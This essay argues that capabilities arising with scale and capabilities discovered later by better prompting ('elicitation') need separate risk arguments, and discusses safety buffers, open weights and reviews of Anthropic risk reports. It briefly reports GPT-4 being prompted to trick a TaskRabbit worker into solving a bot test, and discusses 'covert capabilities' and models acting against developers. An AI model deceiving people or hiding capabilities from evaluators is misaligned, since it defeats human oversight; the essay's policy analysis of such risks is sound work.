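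For elicitation surprises, the case against the word "emergence" seems stronger. The observer-based definitions are respectable, but most people who read about AI now associate the word with larger models and sudden jumps. If they read that an ability emerged in June in a model released in January, they may look for a change in the model when the explanation is a prompt that nobody had tried. They may also think that Schaeffer and colleagues have debunked the result. Wei writes that we don't know the full range of abilities that "have emerged" because nobody has tested every task. Wei is describing abilities that arrived with scale but that people may discover much later, and separate words for the arrival and the discovery are clearer.

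## What the argument about risk needs

Many warnings about AI rest on an argument of roughly this form:

1. As AI models advance, they gain emergent capabilities.
2. Nobody can predict these capabilities.
3. So dangerous capabilities may appear without warning.
4. So developers and governments should take precautions now.

A capability can "appear" in two senses. It may arise in a larger model when smaller models lacked it, or somebody may find it in a model that people have been using for months. Either can happen without warning, so an argument can easily switch from one sense to the other. Philosophers call this equivocation when the argument seems to work only because of the switch.

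Someone might support step 1 with graphs comparing larger and smaller models, illustrate step 3 with a prompt that got more out of an old model, and recommend in step 4 that developers stop training larger ones. Each step sounds reasonable, but stopping would not have prevented the result in step 3, because that model had already been trained.

### Three texts that use the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described this as stepping back from a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". This phrase links emergent capabilities to model size, and a pause fits that concern because a capability that arises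 only in larger models can't arise if nobody trains them.

The institute's supporting material is less consistent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the six-month pause would cover training but not the use of systems already on the market. Yet the FAQs' examples of the danger involve models that already existed. Researchers showed that a model meant to design medicines could generate biochemical weapons, and OpenAI documented that GPT-4 could be prompted into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Both are reasons to worry about what people will find in existing models. Some of the letter's other requests, such as auditing and liability for harm, do apply to those models.

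*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more careful case for regulation. It named an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", meaning that dangerous abilities can "arise unpredictably and undetected", either during development or after release. Under this heading it grouped sudden improvements in larger models, the impossibility of testing every task, fine-tuning by customers, new tools, and prompts that users discover, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

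Anderljung and colleagues avoid the fallacy by giving separate evidence for sudden jumps and for late discoveries, and they recommend measures against both. Their wording marks the difference, since "unpredictably" is about what people know before training and "undetected" is about what they know afterwards. But "arise" is the wrong verb for a prompt that somebody finds two years after release. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) repeats the wording almost exactly in a list of governance challenges. It lists the difficulty of assessing risk as a separate challenge, although undetected capabilities are a large part of what makes assessment difficult.

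The equivocation can also make people worry too little. After Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps come from strict scoring rules, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote of work that had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET takes the remark to be about Wei and colleagues' paper on emergent abilities. The analysis was about comparisons between models of different sizes. Even if it were right about all of them, it would have no bearing on discoveries made after release, such as the effect of "Let's think step by step". A legislator who heard that emergence had been debunked might conclude that surprises after release don't happen either.

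It is better to have two arguments, each with its own evidence.

### The argument from scale

1. Developers will train models with more computation than any existing model.
2. Some of the new models will have capabilities that no existing model has, whatever method people use within a given elicitation budget.
3. Some of these capabilities may be dangerous, and nobody can reliably say before training which model will have them.
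4. So a training run may produce a dangerous capability before anyone is ready for it.

Gradual progress can also surprise people who check it too rarely, so the argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps. Suppose a hacking task has ten independent steps, and a model's success rate on each step rises by 5 percentage points whenever developers double the training computation.

| Training computation | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
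|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70% | 3% |
| 2× | 75% | 6% |
| 4× | 80% | 11% |
| 8× | 85% | 20% |
| 16× | 90% | 35% |

A developer who goes straight from the first row to the last replaces a model that nearly always fails with one that succeeds a third of the time. Training and testing a model at each doubling would give the developer three warnings on the way, even without scoring the steps separately. If some capability does jump, testing at each doubling at least limits how far past the jump the developer goes.

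The argument would be refuted if people could repeatedly state, before training, which dangerous tasks a new model would manage, because premise 3 would then be false. Finding a smooth curve in old results isn't enough, because, as CSET points out, researchers devised the smoother measures only after they had seen the jumps. It also isn't always clear what to measure. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without. The model did not seem to help. It is hard to think of a partial-credit score that would show in advance how large a future model would have to be before it did help.

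CSET describes a mixed forecasting record. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran forecasting competitions for real money. Researchers' 2021 predictions for the following year were far too low on some tasks, but their 2022 predictions for 2023 were much more accurate.

Anderljung and colleagues recommend several measures that answer this argument. Before training a large model, developers should experiment on small versions to predict what it will be able to do. They should also test copies saved partway through training, and avoid large jumps between models. A rule could cap the computation used to train a new model at some multiple of that used for the largest model "known to be safe", with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. The six-month pause was a stricter version of this rule, with the multiple set at one.

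Such a cap is weak because it relies on a model being "known to be safe". If people have underestimated what the largest existing model can do, the next model will start from a higher level than they think. Forecasts have the same weakness. Researchers can use small models' scores with simple prompts to predict how a large model will score with simple prompts, but somebody may later use a better method, and the forecast doesn't cover that. So measures against surprises from scale work properly only if people have a good idea of what existing models can do.

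### The argument from elicitation

1. A finished model may be able to do more than anyone has got it to do.
2. Before release, evaluators usually can't show that the difference is small.
3. After release, many people will try methods that the evaluators did not.
4. Some of what they bring out may be dangerous.
5. So people may discover a dangerous capability in a model that is already in use.

This argument would apply even if developers stopped training new models. Anderljung and colleagues cite a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

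The argument could be wrong, most plausibly at premise 2. Someone could test this by comparing past models' best results at release with their best results two years later, within the same budget of information and computation. If careful testers had come within a few points of the later results every time, late surprises would be a small risk. GPT-5.2's later gains on LongCoT, which needed no further training, suggest otherwise. Premise 2 would also fail for a model that evaluators had fine-tuned on the dangerous task under the conditions Redwood Research set out, because failing the task would then be real evidence that the model can't do it.

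The natural remedy is to search harder for capabilities before release. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to bring in outside experts who are skilled at eliciting capabilities, and to give them enough access to test the whole system and enough time to do it well. They warn that a shallow audit can give false assurance. Time may be the hardest of these to provide. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run trials testing whether the model helped people plan biological attacks.

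### Room for error

Evaluators may miss something even in a thorough search, so the elicitation argument also supports acting before a model reaches the dangerous level in tests. Davidson and colleagues call this a "safety buffer", where protective measures begin at a capability level below the one people currently consider hazardous.

Let $D$ be the score on some task at which a model becomes dangerous, and $b$ the size of the buffer. The developer acts when

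$$E_t^g \ge D - b,$$

where $E_t^g$ is the best score that the developer's testers have reached so far. The model is actually dangerous, within the elicitation budget, when $L_B \ge D$. The rule catches every dangerous model as long as the elicitation gap, $L_B - E_t^g$, is no larger than $b$. The developer can't measure the gap directly and has to estimate it from how much later methods added to earlier models.

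One can also express a buffer in training computation. Suppose people expect models built with today's methods to become dangerous at $10^{27}$ training operations. If they think later methods might be worth 20 times as much training, as several of the methods in Davidson and colleagues' survey were on some tests, precautions should start at $5 \times 10^{25}$. Two methods worth a factor of 5 each would exceed this buffer if their effects multiplied, since together they would be worth a factor of 25. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement methods can provide in combination, so any figure involves guesswork. A larger buffer also applies precautions to more harmless models. In this example, every harmless model trained with between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{27}$ operations gets the same treatment as a dangerous one.

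After release, Anderljung and colleagues would have developers keep track of how customers build on their models and which new methods researchers publish. They suggest repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months. If it puts the model at a different level of risk, the developer should change the safeguards, and should have the legal and technical power to withdraw the model at short notice. (They add that people shouldn't use a model for purposes where its sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous, unless they have a robust backup.)

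They also propose a category for models in which testers have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, perhaps because people may invent new methods later. Developers would monitor these models with particular care and limit who can get the weights. After a set period, such as 12 months, a model could move to the lowest category if no clear evidence of severe risk turned up.

A time limit is a sensible way to stop uncertainty from justifying permanent restrictions. But 12 months may be too short, since the biological trials of GPT-4 took nearly that long. The quality of the search also matters, because a year in which skilled people try many methods provides much more evidence about a model than a year in which hardly anyone looks.

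### When nobody can recall the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, add a filter or retrain it. Once the weights are public, anyone who has copied them can keep using the original. Weights shared with a limited group can also become public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

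Publishing a model's weights matters more to the argument from elicitation than to the argument from scale. Tests before release can find a dangerous capability that a larger model plainly has, and the developer can then decide not to publish the weights. But if the tests miss the capability, the developer publishes in good faith and discovers the danger when it is too late to withhold the weights.

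Suppose a model has a dangerous latent capability, and each month there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a way to bring it out. The chance of discovery is then about 11% within a year and 45% within five years. The developer of a hosted model can respond as soon as the discovery becomes known. If the model has been published, people have to protect themselves by other means, such as repairing vulnerable software.

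Publication also makes the search easier, because users can remove filters and fine-tune the model without the developer's permission. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. The low end of their range for fine-tuning is 0.01% of the training cost, which would be about $5,000 for a comparable model. Many people can therefore afford to improve a model that few organisations could afford to train.

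There is also a good case for publishing weights. Independent researchers can study public weights, so they may find a capability before anybody misuses it, and Anderljung and colleagues agree that publication makes it easier for the public to hold developers to account. Withholding weights keeps the power to withdraw a model, but that may delay the spread of a capability by only a year or two, because other developers commonly match new results within that time. For example, DeepMind developed Gopher about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and Gopher outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

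That time can still be useful. Anderljung and colleagues compare it to keeping a newly found security flaw secret until the company responsible has fixed it. A developer who wants to publish weights could offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights after a period of monitoring. Because publication is irreversible, it seems reasonable to ask for a larger buffer before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

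### Whether the label matters

Someone might object that both arguments make some caution reasonable, because nobody knows everything that present or future models can do. On this view, it matters little whether people call the source of the surprise emergence or elicitation.

For someone deciding only whether AI deserves attention, this is fair. Some precautions serve both purposes. Regular testing during training shows how capabilities grow with scale and lets evaluators start learning early what the finished model can do. The two sources of surprise can also combine. Davidson and colleagues note that many methods become effective only when a model is large enough, so a scaffold that doesn't help one model may make the next one dangerous.

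The label does matter when people choose what to do or judge whether the evidence has changed. A perfect forecast of how capabilities grow with scale, based on today's methods, would not show what a new method could bring out of a model already in use. Nor would perfect elicitation of current models show what a model with ten times the training computation could do. Funding for forecasting and red teams therefore reduces different kinds of ignorance. A government that funded only one because the two kinds share a name would not reduce the other.

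### Whether latent capability can justify anything

A more serious worry is that nobody can refute the claim that a model has an undiscovered dangerous capability. The capability could exist even if every test has failed to find it, so a regulator could use that claim to justify any restriction on any model.

The claim that a model might be able to do something dangerous by some method is true of every model, so it gives no reason to restrict one rather than another. Someone who wants a restriction should name the dangerous task and the budget within which the model could do it, such as 1,000 samples and fine-tuning at 1% of the cost of pre-training. Varied attempts that fail within that budget make this more specific claim less likely, though they can't strictly disprove it.

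The size of the probability matters because restrictions have costs. In a simple calculation, restricting a model is worthwhile if

$$pH > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the restriction prevents the harm, $H$ is the size of the harm and $C$ is everything the restriction costs, including lost benefits. Anyone who may choose $p$ freely can make the inequality come out either way, especially when $H$ is a catastrophe. Evidence should therefore constrain $p$: how close the model came to the dangerous level, how far later methods raised the scores of similar models, and who will have what kind of access.

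Anderljung and colleagues distinguish models in this way. Among their examples, a chatbot that can answer primary-school and some secondary-school biology questions poses no severe risk. An assistant that can read and combine large amounts of scientific literature as well as a person, but can't produce new insights, belongs in the uncertain category. (The example is from 2023, and today's best models can do more.) A new scaffold might well make the assistant dangerous, but it is very unlikely to do the same to the chatbot.

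They also count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. A late discovery that a model can explain something available in any library would not justify withdrawing the model. They list drawbacks of regulation, including slower innovation, more power for large companies and abuse by governments. A regulator who cites undiscovered capabilities should have to weigh these drawbacks, and an expiry date like the 12-month period requires the regulator to produce evidence to keep the restriction in place.

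### Whether an undiscovered capability is dangerous

Another objection is that a capability nobody knows how to use can't hurt anyone. If so, the risk changes when someone discovers the capability, even though the model stays the same.

The risk at release includes the chance that somebody will later find a harmful way to use the model. This is true even though the harm becomes possible only when somebody finds the method, since a criminal can't deliberately use it before then. Similarly, a householder who leaves a window unlocked runs a risk before any burglar tries it.

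The effect of a discovery on risk also depends on who makes it and whether they share it. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability first and keeps the method private, the official estimate of the risk goes up, but the actual risk probably goes down because the developer can add safeguards. If an attacker finds it first and keeps quiet, the actual risk goes up and the official estimate doesn't change, so a model can be at its most dangerous while its estimated risk is still low. If an evaluator publishes the method before the developer adds safeguards, both the estimate and the actual risk go up.

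So evaluators and attackers are in a race. If attackers find the method at a constant rate $a$ and evaluators at a constant rate $e$, the probability that attackers find it first is

$$\frac{a}{a+e}.$$

If attackers find a dangerous capability at a rate of 1% a month and evaluators at 4%, attackers find it first 20% of the time. If the evaluators double their rate to 8%, this falls to about 11%. The real rates are unknown, and the two searches aren't independent, because attackers learn from published research. Still, the formula shows why looking for dangerous capabilities can make the world safer even though it creates knowledge that attackers would want. This holds only if the developer can act on what evaluators find, so finding a capability first helps much less when the weights are public.

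A capability can also cause harm before anyone knows that the model has it. Anderljung and colleagues describe a user who found, years after GPT-3's release, that an odd string of letters made the model malfunction in a way nobody had documented. Anyone could have typed it by accident. An AI agent working on a long task may also arrive at inputs that no tester tried, and software can now search for better methods by itself, as Claude Code did when it wrote the advice that raised GPT-5.2's score.

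### Undiscovered capability in current rules

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign up to it agree to test with state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise the risk that their tests bring out too little of a model's capability, and to match what realistic attackers could do. They also agree to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation during it. These commitments answer the argument from elicitation quite directly. Basing the amount of testing on what attackers could do is also a good choice, because they are the people who might cause the harm.

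Developers' own frameworks call for stronger precautions once a model crosses a capability threshold, so somebody has to judge whether it has. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate AI research. According to the evaluation organisation METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic allowed for modest gains from better scaffolds over three months and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

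The three months amount to an elicitation budget measured in calendar time. It is good that Anthropic stated one, but people may use a model for much longer than that. The survey also measured what staff believed about the model's latent capability, which is weaker evidence than the results of trying to elicit it.

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* published in August 2026, separates the two sources of surprise. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes and, under a separate heading, the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale. A developer could respond to the first with better elicitation and to the second with smaller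 steps between models.

The same report covers Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. When models score near the maximum on a test, better elicitation can't show how much further they could go, so evaluators need harder tasks.

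METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part on the danger that models would act against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, and they attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

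If a conclusion depends mainly on a model's limited capability, a later discovery that the model can do more could overturn it. Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out such a discovery, because they based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Although reading a report can reveal weak reasoning, it can't reveal a capability that the developer's testers missed. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the process.

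METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, for its November review on automated AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

An early-warning threshold is meant to prompt action while the danger is still some way off, but it can do so only if somebody notices that a model has crossed it. Developers therefore need to decide in advance what to do when evaluators can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. One option is to slow the release. According to Axios, OpenAI did this with its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical capabilities for cyberattacks.
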